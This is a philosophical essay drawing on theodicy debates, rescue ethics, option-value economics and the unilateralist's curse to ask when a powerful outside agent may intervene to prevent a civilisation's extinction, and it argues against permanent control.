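| People have a right to it | Safety from assault (requirement 1) | Medical care after an assault (requirement 2) |
| People have no right to it | The offer of God's friendship (requirement 3) | The chance to comfort a victim (requirement 2) |

A human rescuer may have to leave two people to robbers in order to save five others, but Sterba argues that an all-powerful God could save all seven. The victim of an assault has a right to a doctor, but would rather have escaped the assault. A neighbour who comforts her may become a kinder person, but a decent neighbour would also rather it had never happened. Sterba thinks that even the attacker, if he ever repents, will wish that God had stopped him. An all-powerful God could also offer people his friendship without letting anyone suffer first. A good God would therefore prevent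 all horrendous consequences of wrongdoing. Since such consequences obviously occur, Sterba concludes that no good, all-powerful God exists.

A defender of free will can object that God would have to take away the wrongdoer's freedom to prevent the wrong. Sterba agrees, but he thinks we should also count the victim's freedom. In 1998 two men in Wyoming beat a student, Matthew Shepard, and left him tied to a fence, and he died of his injuries. The murder took away all of Shepard's freedom, whereas stopping it would have taken from the two men a freedom that nobody should have. Reichenbach (2021), in *On James Sterba’s Refutation of Theistic Arguments to Justify Suffering*, quotes Sterba's claim that in every such case God would be "securing a more important freedom for the would-be victim".

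Sterba compares God with a just and powerful state. Such a state doesn't try to prevent every lie and insult, because the policing would leave people with very little freedom. But it stops murders when it can, and we would blame it if it stood by. In the imposed war, an agent that stopped the missiles would take away a few ministers' freedom to complete one act, while billions of people would keep all the freedoms they had.

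### Toy freedom and the kidnapped boy

The British philosopher Richard Swinburne worries that if God blocked every serious harm, people would have only a trivial kind of freedom. *Swinburne’s response to the problem of evil* quotes his view that people who could help but never harm one another would have "only very limited responsibility for each other". He thinks freedom is more valuable when it includes the power to do dreadful things. He also thinks victims benefit, because it is good to be of use, even as the means to somebody else's good. Ekstrom finds this claim morally abhorrent when the victims are slaves or people under torture.

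Swinburne is right that responsibility grows with the power to do harm. A babysitter has more responsibility than a child looking after a goldfish. But more responsibility is not always better, and few parents would give a child a loaded gun to increase hers. If the leaders of nuclear powers lost the ability to kill everyone, they would still have more responsibility than almost anyone who has ever lived.

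Sterba's main answer is that God could choose a policy between preventing nothing and preventing everything. Sterba (2021), in *Sixteen Contributors*, asks us to imagine seeing men force a small boy into a car. If we try to stop them and are about to fail, God makes up the difference and the boy gets away. If we do nothing, the men drive off with him, but many miles later police stop them for a broken tail-light and free him, terrified but alive. We could have spared him the terror by screaming or pulling him away, so we bear most of the responsibility for it. Our choices still matter under this policy, although the boy will live whatever we do.

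Sterba originally required God to prevent all "significant" evil consequences of wrongdoing as well as the horrendous ones. William Hasker, a philosopher who defends belief in God, called the result a "moral kindergarten", in which people develop their characters by arguing over the Lego while God waits to step in before anyone gets badly hurt. In response, Sterba limited the requirement to horrendous consequences, which left people more to be responsible for. Sterba (2023), in *Forty Contributors*, reports that Hasker no longer presses the objection.

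An agent that prevented only extinction would still leave people wars, famines, frauds and bad governments to deal with. They could practise courage and compassion as much as anyone in human history has. So the worry that protection would make their freedom trivial is a weak reason to let a civilisation die. But limiting intervention to extinction raises the awkward question of why the agent would stop a war that kills everyone and allow one that kills a third of them.

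### Where the duty would end

Reichenbach thinks that if God must prevent horrendous evils, as Sterba claims, there is no good place to stop. Suppose we rank evils from 1 to 7 and God removes everything at level 7. The evils at level 6 would then be the worst left, so people would regard them as horrendous and God would have to remove them too. The same reasoning would then apply to level 5, and so on down. Eventually God would have to manage the world event by event. People would have no reason to help one another, because God would do it better, and they couldn't plan, because fires and falling rocks would no longer behave predictably.

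Sterba answers that bad things don't become horrendous just because worse ones have gone. If the common cold were the only illness left, nobody would think of it the way we now think of the worst evils. We imprison people for brutal assaults but not for forgetting a friend's birthday, and we wouldn't start imprisoning people for that if assaults disappeared.

If God can cure a cold effortlessly, he seems to need a reason not to. Sterba's comparison with the state provides one. A power that prevented every small harm would have to interfere with people constantly, and they would lose more freedom through the interference than through the harms. So the loss of freedom limits the duty to help, however little effort helping takes.

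Reichenbach also attacks the policy of partial rescue. If the boy's terror is trivial, nobody's character depends on sparing him from it. If it is serious, God shouldn't permit it for the sake of a bystander's character, because that would be allowing evil so that good may come. In another of Sterba's examples, slave traders trick Africans onto a Portuguese ship and, if no bystander warns them, the French navy brings them back, only "a bit traumatized". Reichenbach has visited the castles on Ghana's coast where traders kept their captives chained in the dark, in filth up to their knees. He thinks nobody who had seen the castles could call that ordeal slight.

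Sterba replies that the Pauline Principle allows exceptions and that only his three requirements are strict. This makes his position consistent, but it doesn't make the partial rescue attractive. A swimmer would have good reason to be angry with a lifeguard who could have reached them at once but waited to see whether anyone on the beach would be brave.

Reichenbach concedes that God prevents some evils and must therefore draw a line that may look arbitrary. If that is permissible, an outside agent may surely draw a line for a good reason. Extinction is a natural place for it, because survivors of any lesser disaster can rebuild, punish the guilty and change their institutions. This gives the agent a reason to treat extinction differently, but it wouldn't satisfy the victims of a genocide that the agent had watched without intervening. Even Walzer would have let a neighbouring state stop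 the killing, and it is hard to see why a more capable onlooker should do less.

### Rescuing people without their consent

In *Divine Omnipotence, Divine Sovereignty and Moral Constraints on the Prevention of Evil*, Reitan (2022) raises a different objection, about authority. A just state may police its citizens because it has some right to govern them, and we usually think this right requires their consent. Reitan imagines immensely powerful aliens who land on Earth and replace every government and law with their own. Even if the new laws were sensible and just, people would have a serious complaint. A single Superman who caught muggers would pose no such threat, but if he were strong enough to stop every injustice, in boardrooms as well as alleys, his opinions would in effect become the law of the world. An all-powerful God would reach that point using a tiny fraction of his power, so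 it may be wrong for him to do what a police officer ought to do.

Sterba answers that God could dominate our lives, but that his goodness would lead him to prevent only the horrendous consequences of wrongdoing. This misses part of the complaint, because even a ruler who intervenes only in those cases is one nobody chose. Sterba gives a more useful reply to another critic, Toby Betenson, who had pointed out that a state's authority rests on the will of the people, while God's does not. Sterba answered that the will of the people creates legitimate authority only within the limits of morality, so morality provides the final justification in both cases. If so, lack of consent can't fully justify a bystander's failure to stop a massacre.

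Reitan's objection depends a great deal on how often the agent acts and what it has to control. An agent that disabled one flight of missiles in a hundred years would be more like a stranger who wrestles a knife from a man in the street than like a government, and nearly everyone beneath the missiles would have consented if there had been time to ask. Halting slow ruin by force would make the agent much more like the aliens.

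Salamon (2021), in *The Sovereignty of Humanity and Social Responsibility for Evil Prevention*, goes further and argues that God never intervenes, because he respects humanity's sovereignty over its own world. This is the religious explanation closest to the idea that a civilisation has a right to choose its own course. Sterba objects that murderers and their victims are not exercising sovereignty together, because the murderers use their freedom to suppress that of their victims. His objection applies equally to the imposed war, in which one government acts and everybody else dies, but not to the agreed ending, in which the whole population acts together.

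### A rescuer who is not God

Believers can also reply that God will make it up to the victims after death, which no outside agent could say. Reitan uses this to argue that God may be less entitled than we are to interfere with wrongdoers. A teacher who sees a bully start to attack a smaller child steps in quickly, partly because she can't undo whatever harm he does. If she could completely heal every injury, physical and emotional, she would have less reason to restrain him. Reitan suggests that because God can heal everything, he may never have a good enough reason to override anyone's freedom.

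Sterba argues that even God couldn't fully compensate the victims, because God can't give back the time they lost or erase the past. He also compares this God to a state that starts to reward the good and punish the wicked only once they turn forty. Most of us would ask why the state had let its citizens do whatever they liked to one another until then.

Whoever is right about God, an outside agent can't compensate the dead, even if it could rebuild their cities and preserve their libraries. So if Reitan is right about the teacher, his argument strengthens the agent's duty, because a bystander has more reason to use force in time when it can repair less afterwards.

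The agent also differs from God in that it can be mistaken. It might take a military exercise for an attack, or disable a country's defences just before an enemy strikes. Ekstrom points out that Sterba's first requirement applies only when somebody can "easily" prevent the harm, and asks how anyone is to judge that. A rescue that takes a fallible agent no effort may still not be easy, because the agent has to judge correctly whether and how to intervene. Its duty to intervene is therefore weaker the more often it is wrong and the more harm its mistakes would do. Because it can be wrong, it also has a duty to look carefully before it acts, if there is time.

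How closely the agent was watching also matters. The philosopher Mark Johnston describes parents who don't closely supervise their sixteen-year-old son. The son buys a baseball bat and, while a teacher looks on, beats a schoolmate so badly that the boy never fully recovers. Johnston thinks the teacher permitted the beating and the parents did not. Sterba agrees, but adds that if the parents had stood beside the teacher as their son raised the bat and done nothing, they would be at least as much to blame as the teacher. The agent has been watching for a century, so it doesn't have the absent parents' excuse.

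The agent did not create the civilisation either. Ekstrom gives two arguments that God would have a duty to protect us. First, people are valuable in themselves, so anyone who knows this and can protect them has a reason to do so, though other reasons may outweigh it. Second, anyone who deliberately brings a sentient being into existence has a reason to prevent its pointless suffering. Only the first argument applies to an outsider. Ekstrom also notes that a state has to deal with people as they are, whereas God could have given them better characters. Like the state, the agent did not make the people it deals with, so it is not to blame for their faults and has no creator's duty to look after them permanently.

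A benevolent power that did not create a civilisation lacks a creator's justification for letting it suffer. Swinburne (2023), in *Response to Papers Critiquing God's Moral Goodness*, holds that the same general principles of morality bind God and human beings but apply differently depending on how much power one has. He defends God by comparing him to parents and other carers, who may sometimes let those in their care suffer for a good purpose. *God's less social side*, a hostile review in Times Higher Education, complains that this right is "very limited" for human carers and virtually unlimited for God. Swinburne's reason for the difference, as Sterba explains it, is that God is our supreme benefactor. The power considered here has given the planet only a few warnings, so it is more like a stranger who finds a boy's coat on a rainy day. The boy's mother may let him walk home wet so that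 he learns to remember his coat, but the stranger should return it.

### The child in the pond

In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), Peter Singer argued that the duty to help doesn't depend on any special relationship. If he walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning, he ought to wade in and pull the child out, even though his clothes will get muddy. Singer's principle is that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to prevent it. He thought it makes no moral difference whether the child is ten yards away or ten thousand miles, or whether other people could help.

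The man at the pond didn't create the child and holds no office. If someone asked who had appointed him, he could say that nobody had and that the child was drowning. An outside agent could say much the same about a false alarm. Singer's principle also fits that case better than Sterba's first requirement, which covers only the consequences of immoral actions. The president who launches by mistake may have done nothing immoral. On the definition that Reichenbach uses, a disaster for which nobody is morally to blame counts as a natural evil, like an earthquake. The free-will defence gives hardly any reason to permit it, because nobody chose it. (Sterba has a separate set of requirements for natural evils, which would cover it.)

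Singer's readers have mostly worried that his principle is too demanding. Someone else always needs help, and a person who keeps helping will eventually run out of money, sleep or patience. The rescuer's own sacrifice then limits the duty. An agent that can disable an arsenal with little effort will never reach that limit, so it could be obliged to help with everything. Any limit on its duty would have to come from what the planet's people would lose. Singer's wording allows for such a limit, because he requires us to prevent harm only when we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, and people's control over their own lives may well be that important.

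A duty of rescue also ends sooner than a guardian's duty. Once the child is out of the water, the man should find her a towel and look for her parents, but he has no right to choose her school. He would owe her more if he had dug the pond and left it unfenced. Similarly, an agent that had taught the planet's physicists to build nuclear weapons would owe the planet more than a passer-by does. Our agent did not help create the danger, so its duty is to get people out of a danger they can't escape by themselves, and then to leave them alone.

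A passer-by's duty to save a drowning child is a poor model for slow ruin, which is more like a child wading into the same pond every afternoon. By the tenth rescue, she obviously needs swimming lessons or a fence. The agent can offer the equivalent of lessons without intervening, for example by showing people how a fishery collapses or how to make cheap clean power. If they learn this and still head for ruin, more rescues won't solve the problem. The agent would have to take over the running of their common life, and that goes beyond a passer-by's duty.

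On the childless planet, everyone alive is safe, and the only people the agent could be said to help don't exist. Sterba holds that God had no obligation to create anyone, would have wronged nobody by creating nothing, and had duties only once there were people with needs. If that is correct, even an argument that demands a great deal of God gives the agent no duty to make sure there are more people. Someone who thinks the absence of happy lives is itself very bad could still apply Singer's principle, but they would have to show that forcing people to have children sacrifices nothing of comparable importance, which is very hard to believe.

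### Stopping the missiles but not the decision

In the imposed war, someone is holding the child underwater, so a rescuer has to use force against a person who has made a choice. Sterba divides a wrongful act into stages in which the wrongdoer imagines it, intends it, takes the first steps, and finally harms the victim. He thinks God should leave people free at every stage except the last. He points out that our courts similarly don't punish people for bad thoughts they never act on.

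The agent could therefore stop the imposed war at several points. It could alter the ministers' minds so that they no longer wanted a war, jam the order on its way to the silos, or destroy the missiles over the sea. Altering their minds would be like using, on a smaller scale, the chemical that Walzer says the Swedes must not use. If the agent instead destroys the missiles in flight, the ministers can still deliberate, decide and give the order, and they will be fully guilty of giving it. The agent prevents only the killing of their victims, which the ministers never had a right to carry out.

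This also removes much of the unease about letting an outsider disarm governments, because the agent no longer has to judge what most people on the planet want. It only needs to know that the missiles are about to kill vast numbers of people who haven't agreed to die. It can destroy the other country's retaliatory missiles for the same reason, without deciding which side was right.

Sterba's partial rescue does not extend to letting one missile through to teach the planet a lesson, because one missile can burn a city and his requirements plainly forbid permitting that for such a purpose. The agent can leave many other consequences in place. Everyone will have seen the launch, and the government will have to explain to its own people why it tried to kill them. Banks may close and alliances may break up.

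Blocking consequences may eventually block choices too, however. Marilie Coetsee, one of Sterba's critics, argues that if God always prevented the final step, wrongdoers would eventually be unable even to intend the harm, because people can't seriously intend what they know to be impossible. After a second or third failed launch, no government on the planet could plan a nuclear war. Sterba doesn't think this matters, because good citizens wouldn't complain that a just state had gone too far if it made murder so difficult that people stopped planning it. His reply is convincing about nuclear war itself, but people who know that a stranger can disable whatever they build may come to depend on the stranger in other ways.

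Cheryl Chen, another critic, worries about nearly the opposite, that people might choose to do wrong more often if God prevented the harm. A government might launch its missiles as a gesture, knowing they would never land. Sterba thinks this is unlikely but would still be an improvement. He imagines a world with more Nazis than ours had, who spend long hours planning and are stopped every time, and argues that only the Nazis would prefer the world in which they succeeded.

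The agent would still have to decide what to do about the ministers. Hasker put a similar case to Sterba, in which a dictator starts a war of conquest and loses it, and an angry crowd surrounds his palace. Hasker argued that by Sterba's first requirement, anyone who could easily carry the dictator off to a life of safety and luxury ought to do so, since the crowd's revenge is a consequence of his immoral action. Sterba replied that the requirement covers the harm the dictator inflicted on others, not the punishment they justly impose on him, and Hasker accepted the answer. The agent can therefore leave the ministers to their own people. Lynching them would also be a crime, but the country has police officers and judges who can try to prevent it.

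## Weighing irreversible loss against mistaken rescue

An outside agent might misread what it sees and let a people die who would have wanted to live, or step in when nothing was wrong. Economists who study permanent losses have concluded that the permanence of extinction is a good reason to delay it, but a much weaker reason to take control of a civilisation for ever, since that control may be permanent too.

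### What waiting is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the economist Claude Henry, in a separate paper that year, asked how to decide about a permanent change when nobody yet knows what it would destroy. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, retells Arrow and Fisher's example of a virgin redwood forest that the authorities could either keep for recreation or open to clear-cut logging. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, they would estimate the average value of each use and choose the higher. But if they keep the forest this year, they can still log it next year, whereas they can't undo the logging. If they will know more next year, keeping the forest has an extra value that the averages leave out, which economists call option value or quasi-option value.

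The same reasoning applies to a variant of the agreed ending. On the childless planet, people can change their minds for about forty years. Suppose instead that they have invented a drug that causes permanent sterility, and everyone has agreed to take it on Friday. The agent could hide the drug for a generation, which wouldn't force anybody to have a child. The agent thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the people would endorse the ending in their settled judgement, and a 40 per cent chance that they are acting out of passing despair.

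Suppose the planet's survival counts as 0, an ending its people would endorse as +40, and one they would reject as −50. These numbers are invented, and anyone who thinks extinction is a disaster whatever people want would not accept the +40. Suppose also that a generation's delay reveals the people's settled judgement but counts as −5, because it frustrates and insults people who may know their own minds.

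| | They would endorse it (0.6) | They would reject it (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow it now | 40 | −50 | 4 |
| Prevent it for ever | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delay, then do as they wish | 35 | −5 | 19 |

If the agent had to make a final decision on Friday, it should let people take the drug, which is worth 4, rather than stop them, which is worth 0. But delaying is worth 19, because the agent then gets nearly all of the gain if people meant their choice and avoids nearly all of the loss if they didn't.

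Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, give a general formula, which for this case comes to:

option value = E[max(end, continue)] − max(E[end], E[continue])

Here E means the expected value, or average weighted by probability. The first term is what the agent can expect if it learns the truth and then picks the better course, which is 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 0 = 24. The second is the best it can expect if it chooses without learning the truth, which is 4. The difference is 20, and subtracting 5 for the delay leaves a net gain of 15 over allowing the ending at once. Traeger (2013) points out in *What's the Option?* that economists have used "option value" for both the value of learning (20) and the net gain from postponing (15). The value of learning can never be negative, because the agent can always ignore what it learns.

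In this example, delay is better than allowing the ending now if the chance that people would reject the ending, multiplied by the harm of allowing it in that case, is greater than the harm of delay. The expected harm of allowing it now is 0.4 × 50 = 20 and the harm of delay is 5, so delay is better.

Waiting can be worthwhile even when the evidence favours going ahead. Fisher and Hanemann studied a partly hypothetical case involving a wild relative of maize from the mountains of western Mexico, which breeders could use only if its habitat was preserved. They put the expected future benefits of developing the land at about $3.1 billion and those of preserving it at less than $0.8 billion. They still found an option value of about $0.33 billion, so a planner should leave the land alone for now unless developing it would bring at least that much more in the present period. This effect is not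 always important. According to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a study of Costa Rican forests found that it mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. On our planet, too, much depends on whether +40 and −50 are roughly right.

### What the agent has to learn, and from whom

The calculation depends on the agent learning something during the delay. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explains that an option to postpone is valuable only because the decision maker learns by waiting and can still act on what they learn. If the agent hides the drug for twenty-five years and is as unsure as before, it has lost 5 and faces the same gamble, which leaves it with 4 − 5 = −1.

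The power doesn't need to learn the answer for certain. If the evidence after a generation were right 80 per cent of the time, delay would be worth about 10. Delay would still be better than acting at once as long as the evidence were right at least about two times in three.

Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls another condition "independent learning", meaning that the information arrives whether or not anyone takes the irreversible step. The condition can fail for a forest if nobody can tell how good the soil is until they have cleared some trees. It is more likely to hold for extinction, since a civilisation could not find out whether destroying itself was a good idea by doing it.

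But delay can change the opinion the agent is waiting to discover. If people realise that someone has hidden the drug, they may want it more out of defiance, or they may lose confidence in their own decisions. The electorate will also change, as people who were toddlers on that Friday grow up and some of those who voted die. If the new adults reject the ending, that doesn't show their parents were confused, because the two groups may just want different things. But the new adults would also be ending their own history, so their opinion has at least as good a claim to count.

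### Rescues that can't be undone

Delay must also be reversible. At the end of the generation, the drug must still be available, and the agent must hand it back. Suppose the agent might never do so, because it has grown used to being in charge, and suppose that permanent control is as bad as an unwanted ending, at −50. If the chance of permanent control is one in ten, the value of delay falls from 19 to 11.6. If the chance is above about one in five, the agent would do better to let people take the drug on Friday.

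Sunstein makes a similar point about the environment, where irreversible harms often lie on both sides. Cutting the use of fossil fuels may lead a country to build nuclear power stations, which carry permanent risks too, and money spent on new equipment is gone even if the equipment turns out to be unnecessary. He also points out that every act is irreversible in a trivial sense, because nobody can have the same afternoon twice. Some permanent losses, such as the loss of a wisdom tooth, matter little. So the agent has to consider how bad each loss is as well as whether it is permanent.

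Some interventions would have very serious, permanent effects. A people who discover that a stranger can overrule them can't go back to believing that they are on their own, even if the stranger leaves. A constitution that nobody can amend would be worse, and a change to people's values might be worst of all, because they might never want to change back. If a kindly power had rescued Europe from its wars of religion in 1600 and permanently given everyone the best moral opinions of the day, it would have prevented an enormous amount of killing. But people would have kept burning heretics, because no later generation could have wanted to stop.

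That example also counts against letting a very wise agent choose values and make them permanent. A power in 1600 could have consulted every philosopher alive and still made the same mistake. The agent may be much wiser than those philosophers, but option value depends on what remains to be learned, and an agent that fixed the planet's values would be assuming that there was nothing left to learn.

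Slow ruin also involves permanent losses whether or not the power intervenes, and waiting to learn more may make things worse. Judge Richard Posner, whom Sunstein discusses, argued that because greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for so long, modest cuts now are like buying an option to slow global warming later at a lower cost. An agent that waits a century to be sure the planet is ruining itself may likewise find that only drastic measures are left. Early, limited help would keep more choices open, for example by protecting one breeding ground for ten years so that a fish survives long enough for people to decide what to do about it.

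### Delay and permanent control

Permanent prevention is the worst of the three policies in the table, although it may appeal to people who fear a permanent loss. It removes the chance of giving people something they would have endorsed. The OECD chapter explains that waiting is generally better than committing to preserve something for ever, because whoever waits still preserves it in the meantime and can keep preserving it later if that turns out to be right.

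Judges use something like delay when they grant a preliminary injunction, which stops one side from acting until the court has heard the case. An owner who wants to demolish a listed house on Monday can still do it in June if she wins. Without the injunction, her opponents would gain nothing by winning, because the house would already be gone. The injunction doesn't settle who owns the house, and it is supposed to end with a hearing. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes a general policy of this kind, which accepts some loss to keep things as they are while new information comes in.

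An outside agent could keep postponing the hearing, one generation at a time, until its temporary measure had lasted a thousand years. The arithmetic sets a limit. Another delay is justified only if the remaining chance that people would reject the ending, multiplied by 50, is more than the 5 lost by delaying. Once the agent is 90 per cent sure that they mean it, it should return the drug. Different numbers would give a different stopping point, but any agent that says it is only waiting to learn should be able to say in advance what would satisfy it.

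Stopping missiles in flight is much like delay. It leaves both governments in place, and if their peoples really do want to destroy each other, they can build more missiles and try again. Removing every weapon on the planet and policing its factories forever is a different policy, and the agent can't justify it on the grounds of having been right to stop one launch alone.

### Most alarms are false

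So far the agent has known that an ending was coming and has been unsure only whether people wanted it. Usually it must also judge whether there is any danger. If real dangers are rare, most of the alarms from even a very accurate detector can be false.

Suppose the agent watches 10,000 tense moments, such as military exercises, border incidents and sudden submarine movements. One per cent of them would end in ruin. The agent recognises 95 per cent of the real dangers and mistakes 5 per cent of the harmless moments for dangers.

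| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real danger | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms are real, so when the agent sees an alarm, the chance of real danger is about 16 per cent. Someone who heard that the detector was "95 per cent accurate" might have guessed a much higher chance.

Whether the agent should act on a 16 per cent chance depends on how much harm its mistakes do. If it acted on every alarm, it would make about five mistaken interventions for each disaster it prevented. Suppose ruin does 100 units of harm and a successful rescue does none. If each mistake does 10 units, the mistakes do about 50 units of harm for every 100 the agent prevents, so it should act. If each does 30, they do more than 150, and the planet would be better off if the agent ignored its alarms. The harm done equals the harm prevented when each mistake does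 about 19 units.

The agent should intervene if the probability of danger is greater than M / (M + R), where M is the harm from a mistaken intervention and R is the harm from ruin. If R is 100, the threshold is about 9 per cent when M is 10 and 23 per cent when M is 30. These thresholds are slightly too low, because even a successful rescue does some harm. People may trust their own institutions less afterwards, or take more risks because they expect another rescue.

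The agent can lower M by choosing its method. If it mistakes a test flight for an attack and destroys one unarmed rocket over the sea, it ruins an experiment. If it removes a government that was only holding a military exercise, it may start a civil war. So evidence that is good enough to justify stopping a rocket can be far too weak to justify removing a government.

The power can also check each alarm with a second detector, equally accurate and independent of the first, and act only if both detect danger. It will then act on about 90 of the 100 real dangers and only 25 of the 9,900 harmless moments, so nearly four in five of its interventions will be justified. It now misses ten real dangers rather than five, but makes about 470 fewer mistaken interventions. If each mistaken intervention counts as 10 units of harm, the total harm from missed dangers and mistaken interventions falls from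 5,450 to about 1,220. The officers at NORAD made a similar check in 1979, when they compared the missiles on their screens with what the satellites and radars had detected.

Two detectors that rely on the same faulty sensor are no better than one, and with missiles eleven minutes away there may be no time to check again. When there is time, the agent should normally check before doing anything that would cause serious harm if the agent were mistaken.

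### Five benevolent watchers

A planet could also have more than one protector. Suppose five benevolent civilisations are watching a planet that is in no danger, and any of them could take it over. Each studies the evidence separately and has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it should act. The chance that all five get it right is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, so the chance of a wrongful takeover is about 41 per cent.

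Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. If N watchers each err independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of them acts wrongly is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which approaches certainty as N grows. This can happen even if the watchers are all unselfish and their judgements are correct on average, because the planet's fate depends on whichever watcher is keenest to act. Similarly, the highest bidder for a painting at an auction is often the person who has most overestimated its value.

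One example in the paper is Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who had a dozen or two rabbits sent from England to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have introduced rabbits but had not. Austin reportedly thought a few would do little harm, but they destroyed large areas of farmland.

A single watcher can suffer from something like the curse if it reconsiders every year, because one wrong decision to take permanent control is enough, however often it has previously decided to leave the planet alone. If it has a 1 per cent chance of making that error each year, and the errors in different years are independent, the chance of making it at least once in a century is about 63 per cent, as in the arms race. This is another reason to require stronger evidence for permanent measures than for ones the agent can drop the following year.

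Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which anyone in this position should become less ready to act alone. The watchers could share their evidence and reasoning, which may settle the disagreement. A watcher that can't reach the others could ask what the evidence would look like if it were the most alarmed of the five, and discount its own alarm accordingly. In one of their models, a lone agent should act on any estimated benefit above 0, but the threshold rises to 0.54 for each of two agents and to 1 for each of four. The watchers could also, in the paper's words, "comply in action, defy in thought", keeping their own opinions but leaving the decision to a treaty, a court or a vote.

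In the example, a majority vote cuts the chance of a wrongful takeover to less than 1 per cent, because at least three of the five watchers would have to make the same mistake. Requiring unanimity would make a wrongful takeover even rarer, but any watcher could then block a rescue that the planet needed. If each had a 10 per cent chance of failing to see a real danger, the chance that at least one would block the rescue is again 41 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues count such vetoes as the same curse in reverse, and mention those held by the five permanent members of the UN Security Council.

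All of these figures depend on the watchers' errors being independent. Five civilisations that learned their history from the same archive may all make the same mistake, and their vote would then be little more reliable than one opinion.

Who gets a vote also matters. A vote among those who can intervene may leave out watchers who thought meddling was wrong and so never built the means to do it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest there may be moral grounds for including everyone the decision affects. The billions of people on the planet would then have a say in their own rescue, and would vastly outnumber the five watchers.

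The forum post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects that fully rational watchers would not fall into the trap so easily. A watcher's choice makes a difference only if none of the others acts, and if four equally sensible observers have looked at the planet and done nothing, the fifth should suspect that it has missed something. But if they all reason like this, nobody acts whatever the evidence, and their inaction stops being informative. The post proposes that each watcher act on its alarm only some of the time. With fifteen watchers whose impressions are right three times in four, each would act on about 15 per cent of its alarms. This avoids near-certain error, but the post finds that a majority vote reduces mistakes much faster.

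People don't seem to reason this carefully. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers, doctors and judges. Participants usually acted alone too often, even when others might have known more. But they also disliked being solely responsible for a bad result, which held them back when only a few could act and they knew the stakes were high. An outside agent is in that position, but we have no reason to assume that an alien or a god would share the human fear of blame.

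Another critic thinks conformity would do more harm than the curse. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* lists people who did great good by acting alone, including Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a 1983 warning of American missiles to be false. Bostrom and colleagues accept that history contains many such cases, and that a vote among those with access to the Pentagon Papers would probably have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking them. They reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the vote might have gone the other way if it had included outsiders.

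Tubman is a poor counterexample, because the unilateralist's curse arises among people who all want the common good but disagree about how to achieve it. The slaveholders around her wanted to keep their slaves. Similarly, if four watchers don't care what happens to the planet, the fifth has no reason to defer to them. And a vote that included the people Tubman freed would have supported her, just as the people threatened by the missiles would support a rescue.

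Institutions ordinarily solve much of the problem. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects. The researcher should pass it on, because many later tests exist to catch a dangerous drug. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, new technologies and lightly regulated areas, where nobody is likely to catch a mistake later. An outside agent that nobody can overrule is in a very similar position, so it should be more cautious than the researcher or find somebody who can check its work.

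### If survival outweighs everything

These calculations all set the loss from ruin at 50 or 100, which someone might object is absurdly low. If the planet survives, a thousand trillion people might yet live there. Suppose a mistaken intervention would kill a million people. The agent should then act whenever the chance of preventing ruin is greater than about one in a billion. If survival has infinite value, any chance is enough. The distinctions between delay and control, or between good and bad evidence, would hardly matter, because the stakes would justify any intervention that might help.

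The infinite-value version is easier to answer. A millionth of infinity is still infinity, so an agent that multiplied an infinite loss by its probability would get the same answer for a tiny danger as for a large one. It would have no reason to prefer a rescue that usually works to one that almost never does. Nearly every intervention also has some small chance of causing the ruin it is meant to prevent, so the expected loss would be infinite whether or not the agent acted. Sunstein, in *Paralyzing Principle*, finds a similar fault in the precautionary principle, the idea that we should guard against serious dangers without waiting for proof. Every option carries some risk, so anyone who tried to be cautious about everything would have to rule out every option, including doing nothing.

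Someone who believes in infinite value could repair the argument by always choosing whatever makes survival likeliest and using other considerations only to break ties. But the agent would then have to cancel every wedding on the planet if missile crews tired from attending them raised the chance of accidental war by even one in a trillion. Few people would accept that, and we don't treat other things we call priceless this way. A father who wouldn't sell his daughter for any sum will still drive her to the beach, despite a small chance of a fatal crash. As Sunstein says of environmental losses, something can be different in kind from other goods without being infinitely valuable.

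An enormous but finite value is harder to dismiss, because the agent can still compare probabilities, but it must include the ruin it might cause. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that a government will launch its missiles this year, and that seizing all the arsenals would create a one-in-100,000 chance that another government panics and releases a plague the agent can't stop. Seizing them would make ruin about ten times as likely. Multiplying both risks by a thousand trillion lives doesn't change which is greater. High stakes therefore favour only interventions that lower the total risk, and an agent that acts on faint suspicions often can't tell whether its intervention will do so.

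That reply doesn't cover an agent so competent that total control would make the planet safer. Every election or scientific discovery carries some tiny chance of ruin, so such an agent would always have a reason to intervene. It would have to govern every civilisation it could reach, for ever. But Ord counts an inescapable dystopia as a disaster alongside extinction. If the future is valuable partly because free people will decide what to do with it, permanent control destroys some of the value the agent is trying to protect.

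Someone who cares only about the number of happy lives could answer that contented subjects count for as much as free citizens. The argument from overwhelming stakes then keeps most of its force, and a critic has to reject the view itself, for instance by arguing that people have rights that no number of happy lives can override, or at least that a one-in-a-billion chance of securing those lives can't. Nearly all of the thousand trillion are people who will never exist if the planet ends, and philosophers disagree about whether their absence counts as a loss. The agent doesn't need to count them in the false alarm or the imposed war, because the billions of people already alive are more than enough reason to stop the missiles.

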